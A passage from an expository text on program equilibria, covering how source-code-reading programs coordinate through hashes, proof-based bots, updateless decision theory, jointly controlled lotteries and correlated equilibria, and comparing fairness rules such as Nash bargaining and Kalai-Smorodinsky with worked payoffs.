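Herold and Kuzmics describe a population that does badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma but can still resist invasion. Its members cooperate with each other only some of the time and always defect against strangers. None of Duclaux and colleagues' eight programs behaves like this, so the simulations don't test whether such a population would resist invasion.

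### When the outcomes are equally good

Two programmers who meet once in Hi-Lo have no existing population of programs to displace. Each can see that Hi is best for both and can submit a program that always plays it. They would do this without reading each other's code, so readable code adds little in the case where the view that it is enough looks most convincing.

Robson's argument doesn't apply to pure coordination, because both matches give the same payoff. Suppose a share a of the population always plays A and everyone else always plays B. The first group earns a and the second earns 1 − a, so whichever group starts larger takes over. The population ends up coordinating, but its starting point determines whether it settles on A or B, and two separate populations could settle on different ones.

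Anderlini's theorem doesn't specify the slot either, so one programmer could still submit a program for an equilibrium at A and the other a program for an equilibrium at B. Programmers with no shared history and no slot that stands out to both would have to guess.

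## How identical programs can take different roles

In a coordination game, programmers who have to guess do well if they happen to write the same program, because two copies of "always play A" always match. In an anti-coordination game, those two copies fail because the players need to choose different actions. For example, if two teams share a room and both submit a program that books the morning, neither team can use the room then.

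Reading each other's code doesn't by itself help two copies of a program take different roles. Both copies receive the same text as input, and a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, points out that copies run identically unless they communicate, randomise privately or know which player they are acting for.

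Randomising helps only a little. In the running anti-coordination game, a player who plays A while the other plays B gets 3, and the other gets 1. If each copy plays A with probability q, each player expects

3q(1 − q) + 1(1 − q)q = 4q(1 − q),

which is at most 1, when q = 1/2. If the copies could always make different moves and each player got the better role half the time, each would expect 2.

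The loss can be greater with more players. Istrate discusses the Platonia Dilemma, a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people may each send their name to a referee, and the sender wins a prize only if exactly one name arrives. If everyone follows the same rule and randomises independently, their best option is for each to send a name with probability 1/20. Exactly one name then arrives about 38% of the time. To do better, identical programs need something that differs between them.

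### Numbering the players

The simplest remedy is for the environment to give each program its player number, as in Tennenholtz's model. A program for the anti-coordination game could play A as player 1 and B as player 2, so two copies would always choose different actions.

Istrate gives a program for each kind of game. The program for a version of the battle of the sexes doesn't need the players' numbers, because both players make the same move. The program for an anti-coordination game uses its player's number to choose between the two moves.

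The numbers help only if both programs receive the same numbering. If each program's input labels it player 1 and its opponent player 2, both copies play A. The programmers also have to use the same rule for which player plays A. If one program gives A to player 1 and the other gives A to player 2, both make the same move.

### Comparing the two texts

If the environment supplies no numbers, the programs can use differences between their texts. For example, the program whose text comes first in alphabetical order could play A. To make the comparison, each program needs access to its own text, which *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assumes it has.

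Exact copies have no differences to compare, so each programmer has to add some, such as a comment containing random characters. The programs can then compare hashes, which are numbers that a fixed procedure computes from a text. With a good hash function, changing one character gives a completely different number. The following program uses hashes to decide who plays A:

```
def HashBot(opponent_source):
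    mine = hash(my_source)
    theirs = hash(opponent_source)
    if mine == theirs:
        return A or B with probability 1/2 each
    if mine + theirs is odd:
        return A if mine > theirs, otherwise B
    else:
        return A if mine < theirs, otherwise B
    # random comment: 7f3k9q2x
```

If the sum of the hashes is odd, the program with the higher hash plays A. If the sum is even, the program with the lower hash plays A. Both programs compute the same sum, so they agree on who plays A. Each player's expected payoff is about 2, since each is equally likely to get either role.

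HashBot plays A about half the time against any text. It doesn't check whether its opponent is a copy, and it doesn't need to punish other programs. A program that reads HashBot and makes the opposite move gets 1 when HashBot plays A and 3 otherwise, for an average of 2, which is the most any opponent can expect. A program that always plays A averages only 3/2, because it makes the same move as HashBot half the time, although HashBot's programmer then averages only 1/2.

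HashBot does badly against similar programs that choose the winner differently. Suppose the other program also computes both hashes and adds them, but uses the sum to look up a digit of pi and gives A to the program with the higher hash if that digit is odd. The two rules agree about half the time. When they disagree, both programs play A or both play B. Each player's overall expected payoff is therefore about 1, no better than if two copies of the same program flipped coins.

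### Padding the code to win

Each programmer would rather play A, so each has a reason to choose the comment carefully instead of at random. Under the alphabetical rule, a programmer can easily do this by putting a comment full of a's at the top of the file. If both programmers choose the best comment that the rules allow, their texts may be identical again, in which case the programs fail to coordinate.

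HashBot's use of odd and even sums makes it harder to gain an advantage by choosing a comment. A programmer can try many comments and keep the one that gives the highest hash, but the program with the higher hash plays A only if the sum of the two hashes is odd. Suppose that hashes run only from 0 to 9. A program with hash 9 plays A against 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a program with hash 4 plays A against 1, 3, 6 and 8. Whatever its hash, a program plays A against either four or five of the other nine hashes. This difference is negligible with the much larger range of a real hash function, so no choice of comment gives a noticeable advantage against an opponent whose comment is random.

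This protection depends on both programmers submitting at the same time. A programmer who saw the other's text first could keep changing the comment until the comparison favored them, which would take about two attempts on average because each succeeds about half the time. A programmer who leaves out the random comment, or uses a predictable one, takes the same risk even when submission is simultaneous, because the opponent may guess the text and prepare a winning reply. Each programmer therefore has a reason to add a random comment, whatever the other does.

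### Random identifiers

Each programmer can write a random number into a marked place in the code instead of hashing the whole text. Two programs can then check that the rest of their code is identical and use the two numbers to assign roles. Computer scientists use similar methods to choose a leader among identical machines in a network.

If each programmer draws independently from n equally likely identifiers, both draw the same one with probability 1/n. If the programs collide whenever the identifiers match, and otherwise each player is equally likely to get A, each expects 2(1 − 1/n). With ten identifiers, this is 1.8. If the programs instead flip coins after a match, each player expects 1 from the coin flips, which raises the overall expected payoff to 1.9. With a million identifiers, matches are so rare that the expected payoff is almost 2, much as in Vartiainen's version of the game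 when complexity reduces payoffs only slightly.

The programmers have to draw the numbers before they submit, so that each program can read the other's number.

The rule for comparing identifiers also matters. If the program with the lower number always plays A, a programmer can simply choose the lowest number. Against an opponent who picks at random from ten identifiers, this gives an expected payoff of at least 3 × 9/10 = 2.7. If both programmers do it, their programs always tie and face the original game again. HashBot's rule, based on whether the sum is odd or even, removes most of this advantage. The programs can also combine their numbers in a lottery.

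### Programs that prove who will swerve

*Modal Chicken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies FairBot's proof-based method to Chicken. Going straight corresponds to A in the running example and swerving to B, although in Chicken both drivers can swerve with little harm. The post defines the program CarefulBot, which swerves if it can prove that its opponent will go straight, and otherwise goes straight.

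A more complicated program, AstuteBot, goes straight if it can prove that its opponent could predict this and would swerve in response. Otherwise it swerves. According to the post, each program swerves against its own copy, and AstuteBot beats CarefulBot by going straight while CarefulBot swerves. The author qualifies these results with "If I didn't mess up" and ends by suggesting that they may all be nonsense.

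The result about two CarefulBots is wrong, as readers pointed out in the comments on *Modal Chicken*. To swerve against its copy, CarefulBot would have to prove that the copy goes straight. But the copy makes the same move, so it would swerve too, and the proof would be of something false. If the proof system is sound, both programs go straight and crash. One commenter also found that the post's informal description of AstuteBot doesn't match the more formal one, so the claims about AstuteBot are uncertain.

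A commenter suggested reversing the default, so that the program swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Two copies of this program both swerve. If they went straight, each would have proved the false statement that the other swerves. This avoids a crash, but the copies still make the same move, so they would each get 0 in the anti-coordination game used as the running example.

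Programs with this reversed rule can take different roles if their proof systems differ in strength. Suppose one program uses ordinary arithmetic and the other adds the axiom that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. The commenter concluded that the program with the stronger system goes straight and the other swerves.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The stronger program swerves only if its system fails to prove something. To prove that the stronger program swerves, the weaker system would have to prove that the stronger system is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. It can't do that, so the weaker program finds no proof and swerves. The stronger system can prove that this will happen, so the stronger program goes straight.

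Under the original CarefulBot rule, the program with the stronger proof system swerves instead, because it proves that its opponent will go straight. Whether a stronger system is an advantage therefore depends on the rule. Under the reversed rule, each programmer wants the stronger system, and there is always a stronger one to choose. If both choose the same system, the programs are again identical and both swerve.

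### Wei Dai's problem of the two copies

Copies that receive different inputs must still decide which input goes with which move. Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, described this difficulty in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010), using a problem quoted in *Functional Side Effects*, a later post about the theory. A person is copied, and one copy receives the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, they get nothing.

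Dai's original theory, UDT1, chooses an output for the input it has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. On input X, the program chooses the output Y that maximises

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E),

where E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its value, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability the program assigns to that history if it returns Y on input X.

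In the copies problem, copy 1 has no more reason to choose A than copy 2 has. If each expects the other to choose either option with probability 1/2, both options look equally good. Breaking the tie alphabetically would make both copies choose A, so they would get nothing. The program would succeed if it already assumed that copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, but the opposite assumption would work equally well, and nothing in the problem favours either.

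Dai's revised theory, UDT1.1, chooses a complete table of answers before using its input. McAllister writes the value of a table f as

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E).

The program finds the best table and only then looks up the answer for the number it received. There are four possible tables:

| Answer to input 1 | Answer to input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
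| B | B | $0 |

Two tables are equally good, so this works only if both copies break the tie in the same way. If both choose the alphabetically first of the two, copy 1 plays A and copy 2 plays B. If each flips its own coin, they choose the same table only half the time and otherwise make the same move, so each copy's expected payoff is $5. A rule such as "choose the table in which I play A" always fails, because the copies then choose different tables.

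Exact copies will break the tie identically if they use a deterministic rule and choose a table before considering their numbers. Two programs by different authors that both use UDT1.1 would collide if they listed the tables in different orders.

Choosing whole tables also takes much more computation in larger problems. According to *UDT1.01*, another post about the theory, the number of tables grows double-exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible observations and two moves at each of ten steps, there are about 1,000 situations to plan for and about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tables.

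*Functional Side Effects* raises a different objection, that each copy chooses as though it controlled the other. The paper accepts this when the copies want the same thing, but not when their preferences differ. In a program game, identical programs can act for programmers with different preferences. In the running anti-coordination game, player 1 gets 3 from the table "1 plays A, 2 plays B", and player 2 gets 3 from the opposite table. If each copy chooses the best table for its own programmer, both play A and get 0.

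The copies can avoid this by choosing the table with the highest total payoff. Both tables total 4, so the copies break the tie with a shared alphabetical rule, but this gives player 1 the better role every time.

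## The case for a shared lottery written into the programs

The programmers could flip a coin to decide which player gets the better outcome, instead of using a rule that always favours one player. In the battle of the sexes, both programs could play A on heads and B on tails. Each player would get 3 half the time and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2. This works only if both programs use the same coin flip, and a program that flips its own coin has no way to show the other how it landed.

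### The limit on separate randomising

Suppose player 1's program plays A with probability p and player 2's program independently plays A with probability q. The players expect

U₁ = 3pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) and U₂ = pq + 3(1 − p)(1 − q).

The difference between the two expected payoffs is 2(p + q − 1), so they are equal only if p + q = 1. In that case 1 − p = q and 1 − q = p, and each player expects 4pq, which reaches its maximum of 1 when both probabilities are 1/2. A shared coin gives each player an expected payoff of twice that maximum.

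Independent programs can't reach any split, equal or unequal, on the straight line between (3, 1) and (1, 3). The two payoffs add up to 4 after a match and 0 after a mismatch, so the expected total is four times the probability of a match. Independent programs are certain to match only if both always play A or both always play B, and those choices give only the endpoints, (3, 1) and (1, 3).

Tennenholtz's folk theorem has the same limit, because it covers only payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently. He notes in a footnote that his construction doesn't use the "convex hull" of programs (all the averages that a lottery over programs could produce), and he leaves mixtures of programs for further study.

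### The exclusive-or program

The programmers can build a shared coin out of two separate ones. Before submitting, each flips a fair coin and writes the result, 0 or 1, in a marked place in the code. The rest of the code is a template that both programmers use:

```
def LotteryBot(opponent_source, my_number):
    my_bit = 0    # the programmer writes 0 or 1 here
    if template(opponent_source) != template(my_source):
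        return A if my_number == 1, otherwise B
    if bit(opponent_source) == my_bit:
        return A
    else:
        return B
```

The function `bit` returns the digit in the marked place, and `template` returns the text without that digit. Suppose player 1 writes 0 and player 2 writes 1. Each program removes the two digits, finds that the remaining texts are identical, and compares the digits. The digits differ, so both programs play B. The table shows all four cases.

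| Player 1's bit | Player 2's bit | Both programs play | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | 3, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | B | 1, 3 |
| 1 | 0 | B | 1, 3 |
| 1 | 1 | A | 3, 1 |

The programs play B when the exclusive-or of the two bits is 1. The exclusive-or is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree.

Neither programmer can bias the draw. If player 2's coin is fair, the bits agree with probability 1/2 whether player 1 writes 0 or 1, so player 1's expected payoff is 2 either way. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (Solan, Solan and Solan, 2018) explains that computer security uses the same method. If a system takes the exclusive-or of bits from several random number generators, an attacker who controls all but one still can't change the odds.

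A programmer can also deviate by submitting a program with a different template, in which case the other player's LotteryBot plays its owner's favourite move. If player 2 deviates, player 1's LotteryBot plays A, and player 2 gets at most 1, by playing A too. Likewise, if player 1 deviates, player 2's LotteryBot plays B, and player 1 gets at most 1. Deviating therefore lowers a player's expected payoff from 2 to at most 1, so two LotteryBots with fair random bits are in equilibrium.

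Although each programmer is indifferent between the two bits, flipping a fair coin protects a programmer by guaranteeing an expected payoff of 2 whatever bit the other writes. If player 2 instead writes 1 with probability 0.6 and player 1 learns this, player 1 can also write 1 and expect 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, which leaves player 2 with 1.8.

In the battle of the sexes, LotteryBot is stricter than it needs to be. It could read only the marked digit in the opponent's text. Player 1's program would then play A half the time, whatever digit player 2 had written. Player 2 could submit any code around the digit, but the best it could do is match player 1's move every time, for an expected payoff of 2. This looser version would still work if one programmer added a space or renamed a variable.

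The same idea works in the anti-coordination game if the programs know their player numbers. When the bits agree, player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B, and when the bits differ, they swap actions. Each player's expected payoff is 2, and unlike random identifiers, the bits never produce a tie that the programs have to break.

### Other odds and biased coins

To get odds other than 1/2, each programmer can write a random whole number from 0 to n − 1 into their program. The programs add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by n. Both play A if the remainder is less than a number k in the template, and B otherwise.

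For example, let n = 4 and k = 3. If player 1 writes 2, the remainder is 2, 3, 0 or 1, depending on whether player 2 writes 0, 1, 2 or 3. If player 2 chooses at random, each remainder is equally likely, whatever player 1 writes. Both programs therefore play A with probability 3/4, and the players' expected payoffs are 2.5 and 1.5.

In general, player 1 expects 1 + 2k/n and player 2 expects 3 − 2k/n. Both payoffs are at least 1, the most a deviator can get, so LotteryBot can support any of these odds in equilibrium, whether or not they are fair.

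Biased coins are harder to deal with because a programmer can change the odds by choosing a bit instead of flipping for it. If each programmer's coin gives 0 with probability 0.6, the bits agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A programmer who writes 0 on purpose raises this to 0.6.

Solan and colleagues show how to repair the lottery if the coins' odds are known. In a program game, each programmer could write down a long list of flips, and the programs could compare the lists, score each position, and add up the scores. With these coins, a position scores −0.16 if both flips are 0, −0.36 if both are 1, and 0.24 if they differ. If player 1 writes 0, the average score is 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0. If player 1 writes 1, it is 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × (−0.36), which is also 0.

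The programs stop once the squares of the scores add up to a set amount. If that amount is large, the total score follows a bell curve centred on zero, even if one programmer chose every flip on purpose. The programs can then play A if the total is negative and B if it is positive, and the programmers can make the odds as close to even as they like.

### The general theorem

Kalai and colleagues prove that lotteries of this kind can support every payoff pair that some lottery over outcomes can produce, provided each player gets at least their minimax value. Unlike in Tennenholtz's theorem, the lottery can correlate the players' moves.

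Each player submits a device (x, r, s), where x describes a lottery over the outcomes of the base game, r is a number between 0 and 1, and s is a fall-back move. If both players name the same lottery, the devices add r₁ and r₂, keep only the fractional part, and use it to draw the outcome. If they name different lotteries, each device plays its fall-back move. A player can also replace x with a special symbol meaning "no lottery", in which case both devices play their fall-back moves.

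In the battle of the sexes, the fair lottery over the outcomes (A, A), (A, B), (B, A) and (B, B), in that order, is x = (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2). If the fractional part of r₁ + r₂ is at most 0.5, it therefore stands for (A, A), and if it is above 0.5, it stands for (B, B). For example, if r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the fractional part is 0.3, and both devices play A. If r₂ = 0.9, the fractional part is 0.6 and both play B.

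The proof has two steps. First, if player 2 draws r₂ uniformly from the whole interval, the fractional part of the sum is also uniform whatever r₁ is, so player 1 can't gain by choosing a particular r₁. Second, if a player names a different lottery, the other draws the fall-back move from a strategy that holds the deviating player to at most their minimax value, which is no more than the agreed lottery gives them.

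The second step requires each player to draw the fall-back move before submitting, because the devices output definite moves. The move then becomes part of the device, and if an opponent's device could read the move, it could respond and escape the punishment. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by allowing only devices that don't respond to the other's fall-back move. They also suggest a device that punishes any opponent whose device does respond to that move.

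Programs that read each other's full source code need another solution, because nothing in the text is hidden. They can put the random numbers for the lottery in the text, where both can read them, and draw their punishments only when they run, as in Tennenholtz's model. LotteryBot doesn't need a random punishment for the fair lottery, because playing its owner's favourite already limits a deviator's payoff to 1.

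The theorem uses infinitely many devices, since x and r can take any value. Kalai and colleagues give a finite version for lotteries whose odds are multiples of 1/n, in which each player picks r from n equally likely values. With a million values, r takes about 20 bits. They also show that finitely many devices can support every payoff exactly only if the allowed payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The battle of the sexes fails this condition because of the slanted line between (3, 1) and (1, 3), but the finite version can come as close to any point on that line as the programmers want.

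### Why the bit has to be in the text

If a programmer leaves the coin flip to the program, with a line such as `my_bit = random()`, the other program can read that line but not the result. The programs' moves are then independent, so an equal split gives each player at most 1.

A program could also compute its bit from the other's text. Player 2 might replace the digit with an instruction to use the opposite of player 1's bit, so the bits always differ and both programs play B. LotteryBot rejects this program because its template differs. If LotteryBot accepted instructions as well as digits, both programmers could write such an instruction, and each program would need the other's bit to compute its own.

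A digit in the text works because the programmer chooses it before seeing the other program and can't change it afterwards. As with HashBot, both programmers have to submit at the same time, since a player 2 who saw player 1's digit would write the opposite one and get 3.

Kalai and colleagues describe a similar lottery for two people signing a contract about one indivisible item, such as custody of a child. Each player can insist or yield. If exactly one insists, that player gets 3 and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get nothing. Each player submits a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. The contract gives the item to player 1 if the numbers match and to player 2 if they don't, so a player who picks a number at random has an expected payoff of 2.5 whatever the other writes.

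They add that cryptography can replace the envelope. Each player submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can feasibly tell which, but the player can prove it later by revealing the factors. In a program game, this would protect the programmer who submits first, but it would require an extra stage because the programs can't count the factors either. Both programmers would have to reveal their factors before the programs could choose a move.

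Text can carry private information between programs, just as it carries random bits. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability, and two players have to meet there to dig it up. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is where they live. If they can't communicate, they succeed at most two-thirds of the time.

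With devices, a player who has the treasure at home submits a device that always stays there. A player whose home doesn't have the treasure submits a device that goes to the other player's home if the other device stays put, and to the third place otherwise. The players then always meet at the treasure, because each device shows which kind of player submitted it.

### A public coin

The programmers wouldn't need to write bits into their code if both programs received the same random number as input. Each could submit a program that plays A if the number is below 1/2 and B otherwise, without reading the opponent's code. The two programs would then choose the same action even if they had no lines of code in common.

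This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a concept Aumann introduced in 1974. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes a random device that suggests a move to each player. Both players know the odds, but each learns only their own suggestion. The suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. For player 1, this means that for every suggested move j and every alternative m,

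Σₖ P(j, k) [u₁(j, k) − u₁(m, k)] ≥ 0,

where P(j, k) is the probability that the device suggests j to player 1 and k to player 2. With a fair coin in the battle of the sexes, the sum is 1/2 × (3 − 0) = 3/2 when the device suggests A, and 1/2 × (1 − 0) = 1/2 when it suggests B. Player 1 therefore obeys both suggestions, and so does player 2 by the same reasoning.

Private suggestions can give players higher expected payoffs than a public coin. In Aumann's version of Chicken, both players get 6 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. A device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player what to do. Each player's expected payoff is 5. A player told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving then gives an expected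 (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going straight gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so the player obeys. If the device announced the whole outcome, a player who learned that both were supposed to swerve would go straight.

LotteryBot-style programs could support the same lottery without any secrets by drawing one of the three outcomes in full view of each other. A programmer who added the exception "go straight if the other swerves" would have submitted a different template, and the other program would respond by going straight. The other program can react this way because it reads the changed text, whereas in a correlated equilibrium a player who disobeys doesn't affect the other's move. The programs could even swerve every time, for 6 each.

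Kalai and colleagues show how large this difference can be with a game in which each player fights or relinquishes. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if neither fights, both get 0. Fighting is better for a player whatever the other does, so the only correlated equilibrium gives 2 each. A shared lottery over who fights gives 5 each on average, and devices can support it because a player who deviates faces an opponent who fights. If each player instead fights independently with probability p, each expects 10p − 8p², which is at most 3.125.

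A concept between the two requires players to accept the random device before they learn its suggestion. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a review of Aumann's 1974 article, call this a coarse correlated equilibrium. A player who refuses the device chooses a move alone, while the other still follows the device. In the battle of the sexes, player 1 could refuse and play A against an opponent who plays A half the time, for an expected payoff of 3/2. Refusing LotteryBot's lottery is worse, because the other program then stops following the lottery and plays its owner's favourite.

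Cooper and colleagues combine a public random source with programs that simulate each other. Both programs read the same sequence of random numbers, and their position in it determines how many rounds of simulation they run, so they always stop together. With this source, their programs can support any payoffs that a lottery can produce, provided each player gets more than their minimax value.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that programmers without a public source of randomness could each write a random string of bits into their program. The programs would take the exclusive-or of the strings and use the result to generate a longer random-looking sequence. However, a finite string allows only a limited number of simulation rounds. A program that recognised the last possible round could rule out being in a simulation and deviate without another program detecting it. They hope that long strings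 would make this too difficult to exploit, but leave the question for future work.

People follow shared random suggestions in laboratory experiments. Forges and Ray report that participants in games like the battle of the sexes avoid mismatches by following a device that picks one of the two matches at random. In a Chicken experiment by Duffy and Feltovich (2010), participants followed about 75% of suggestions when the device formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% when it didn't. But the experimenters supplied the device and told both participants about it, whereas two programmers who can't talk have to come up with the same lottery independently.

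### Choosing a template

LotteryBot shares CliqueBot's main weakness, because there are infinitely many programs like it and they don't recognise each other. One programmer's version might play A when the bits agree, and another's when they differ. The programmers might also mark the bit differently, or one might add numbers modulo 10 instead of comparing bits. If the templates differ, player 1's program plays A and player 2's plays B, so both players get 0. LotteryBot is therefore better than the mixed equilibrium, which gives 3/4 each, only if the programmers choose the same template with probability above 3/8.

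In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, which presents an earlier version of their folk theorem, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues suggest a default lottery, such as one that maximises the sum of the players' payoffs. Players who accepted the default would only have to submit a random number. In the battle of the sexes, maximising the sum doesn't determine a single lottery, because every lottery between the two matches gives a total of 4.

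The lottery does make the problem easier in one respect. In the original game, the programmers disagree about whether to meet at A or B. If they have to choose among templates that all give even odds, they no longer disagree, because each of them gets 2 from any template they both use. Choosing a template is then a pure coordination game, which a single message from one programmer to the other would solve. The sender would have no reason to prefer one template over another, whereas in the original game they would announce their own favourite meeting place. But templates can also have different odds, and player 1 would prefer one that plays A more often.

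## Which division counts as fair when the outcomes are unequal

The programmers have to choose a lottery's odds before they can write it into a template. In the running battle of the sexes, symmetry suggests a fair coin. If the two players trade places and A and B trade names, the payoffs stay the same, so a rule that ignores who is player 1 would give both matches the same odds. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) argues that a fair coin toss is the most reasonable way to coordinate in any symmetric game of this kind.

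Many meetings don't have symmetric payoffs. Suppose that slot A suits player 1 especially well, so that meeting at A gives (4, 1), meeting at B gives (1, 2) and a mismatch gives (0, 0). The game now changes when the players trade places, so symmetry no longer determines which odds are fair. The equilibrium condition doesn't narrow the choice either, because LotteryBot can support any odds, as it can in the symmetric game.

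### Five rules for one game

If both programs play A with probability p and B otherwise, the players expect

U₁ = 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p and U₂ = p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p.

Raising p increases player 1's payoff by three times as much as it lowers player 2's. A programmer who wanted the highest total payoff would therefore always choose A, which leaves player 2 with 1. Most ideas of fairness require some sharing, but they differ on how much.

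Under equal chances, each player is equally likely to get their favourite, so the players meet at A with probability p = 1/2. Under equal payoffs, both players get the same payoff on average, so 1 + 3p = 2 − p, which gives p = 1/4.

John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950. It maximises the product of the players' gains, where each player's gain is the difference between their payoff and what they would get without an agreement. At the maximum, a small change in the odds raises one player's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. If the players would mismatch without an agreement, they start from (0, 0), and the product is

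(1 + 3p)(2 − p) = 2 + 5p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 5/6.

But players can do better than 0 without an agreement. Player 1 can secure its minimax value of 4/5 by playing A with probability 1/5, and player 2 can secure its minimax value of 2/3 by playing A with probability 2/3. The product of their gains over these values is (1/5 + 3p)(4/3 − p), which is highest at p = 19/30, or about 0.63. Player 1 does worse from this starting point than from 0, because 4/5 is a fifth of player 1's best payoff, while 2/3 is a third of player 2's.

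The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both players the same fraction of the most they could gain. Starting from (0, 0), player 1 could gain at most 4 and player 2 at most 2, so player 1 should get twice as much as player 2. Setting 1 + 3p equal to 2(2 − p) gives p = 3/5, and each player then gets 70% of their best payoff.

| Rule | Probability of A | Expected payoffs | Compares the players' payoff scales |
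|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 1/2 | 2.5, 1.5 | No |
| Equal payoffs | 1/4 | 1.75, 1.75 | Yes |
| Nash product from (0, 0) | 5/6 | 3.5, 1.17 | No |
| Nash product from (4/5, 2/3) | 0.63 | 2.9, 1.37 | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky from (0, 0) | 3/5 | 2.8, 1.4 | No |

All five rules give p = 1/2 in the symmetric game. Researchers who design cooperating agents still treat the choice among such rules as open. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026), for example, describes fairness as context-dependent and compares four rules instead of adopting one.

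### Comparing the players' payoffs

The last column of the table matters because the payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent a player's preferences among risky options. Roth and Malouf explain in *Shared information in bargaining* that preferences determine these numbers only up to an interval scale, which means that the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as with temperature.

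Doubling all of player 2's payoffs therefore describes the same preferences. Meeting at A now gives (4, 2) and meeting at B gives (1, 4). Equal payoffs then requires 1 + 3p = 4 − 2p, so p rises from 1/4 to 3/5. Maximising the total also depends on how payoffs are scaled, because multiplying player 2's original payoffs by four would make B the better choice. The other four rules in the table give the same odds after the doubling.

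In the doubled game, both players have a best payoff of 4, so equalising payoffs gives the same answer as Kalai-Smorodinsky, p = 3/5. Kalai-Smorodinsky in effect rescales the payoffs so that both players have the same best payoff, then equalises them.

The rules also differ in who benefits when one player's prospects improve. Suppose meeting at A originally gave (2, 1) and meeting at B gave (1, 2), so that every rule in the table gave each player an expected payoff of 1.5. Raising player 1's payoff at A from 2 to 4 produces the lopsided game. Player 2's expected payoff then rises to 1.75 under equal payoffs and stays at 1.5 under equal chances. It falls to 1.4 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and to 1.17 under the Nash product from (0, 0), although player 2's payoffs at A and B have not changed.

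Stastny and colleagues list Kalai-Smorodinsky among the rules under which nobody loses when a payoff rises. That is true if both players' best possible payoffs stay the same, but here player 1's has doubled.

In experiments, people compare payoffs when they have a familiar unit for doing so. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews three experiments in which pairs bargained over lottery tickets. A participant with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning their own prize, and both participants got nothing if they failed to agree. Since each participant could win only that prize or nothing, changing its size only rescaled their utility. Nash's rule therefore predicts the same division of tickets whatever the prizes are.

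Players who knew only their own prize divided the lottery tickets almost equally. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize tended to get more tickets, which brought their expected winnings closer together. With prizes of $20 and $5, the $5 player would need 80% of the tickets to make expected winnings equal. In an experiment with those prizes, the shift towards giving that player more tickets depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both amounts.

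Another experiment stated the prizes in chips. Participants who knew how many chips the other could win, but not what they were worth in money, again divided the tickets about equally. Two programmers could likewise choose different rules because one thinks of the payoffs as money and the other as utilities.

### When two programs use different odds

Suppose both programs receive the same random number between 0 and 1, and each plays A if the number is below its own threshold and B otherwise. Player 1's programmer considers equal chances fair and sets the threshold at 1/2, while Player 2's programmer considers equal payoffs fair and sets it at 1/4. Both programs play A if the number is below 1/4 and B if it is above 1/2, but if it falls between the two thresholds, Player 1's program plays A and Player 2's plays B.

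The programs therefore mismatch a quarter of the time, and the expected payoffs are

1/4 × (4, 1) + 1/2 × (1, 2) = (1.5, 1.25).

Player 1 would have got 2.5 and player 2 would have got 1.5 under equal chances. Each would have got 1.75 under equal payoffs. Both players do worse than they would have if they had used the same rule, whichever one it was.

This happens with any two thresholds in this game. The probability of a mismatch is the difference between them, and each player loses at least that much compared with both players using the same one of the two. Both players would have gained if one programmer had adopted the other's threshold, but if both programmers had done so, they would have swapped thresholds and mismatched just as often. Stastny and colleagues prove a related result for equilibria that maximise different measures of welfare. If a player uses a strategy from one equilibrium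 and the opponent uses a strategy from the other, the player can expect no more than the lower of the payoffs they would get in the two equilibria.

The size of the loss depends on which rules the two programs use. Kalai-Smorodinsky and the Nash product from the minimax values differ by only 1/30. If one program uses equal payoffs and the other uses the Nash product from (0, 0), they mismatch 7/12 of the time. Player 2's expected payoff is then about 0.58, below the 2/3 that player 2 could have secured alone.

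*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) concludes that Nash's rule may serve as a good Schelling point, a choice that people who can't communicate might each expect the other to make. But two programs can both use Nash's rule with different starting points. If one starts from (0, 0) and the other from the minimax values, their thresholds differ by 1/5. Player 2's expected payoff is then about 0.97, slightly less than the 1 it would get if both programs always played A.

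Two LotteryBots with different odds do even worse. Their templates differ, so they always mismatch.

### Taking turns

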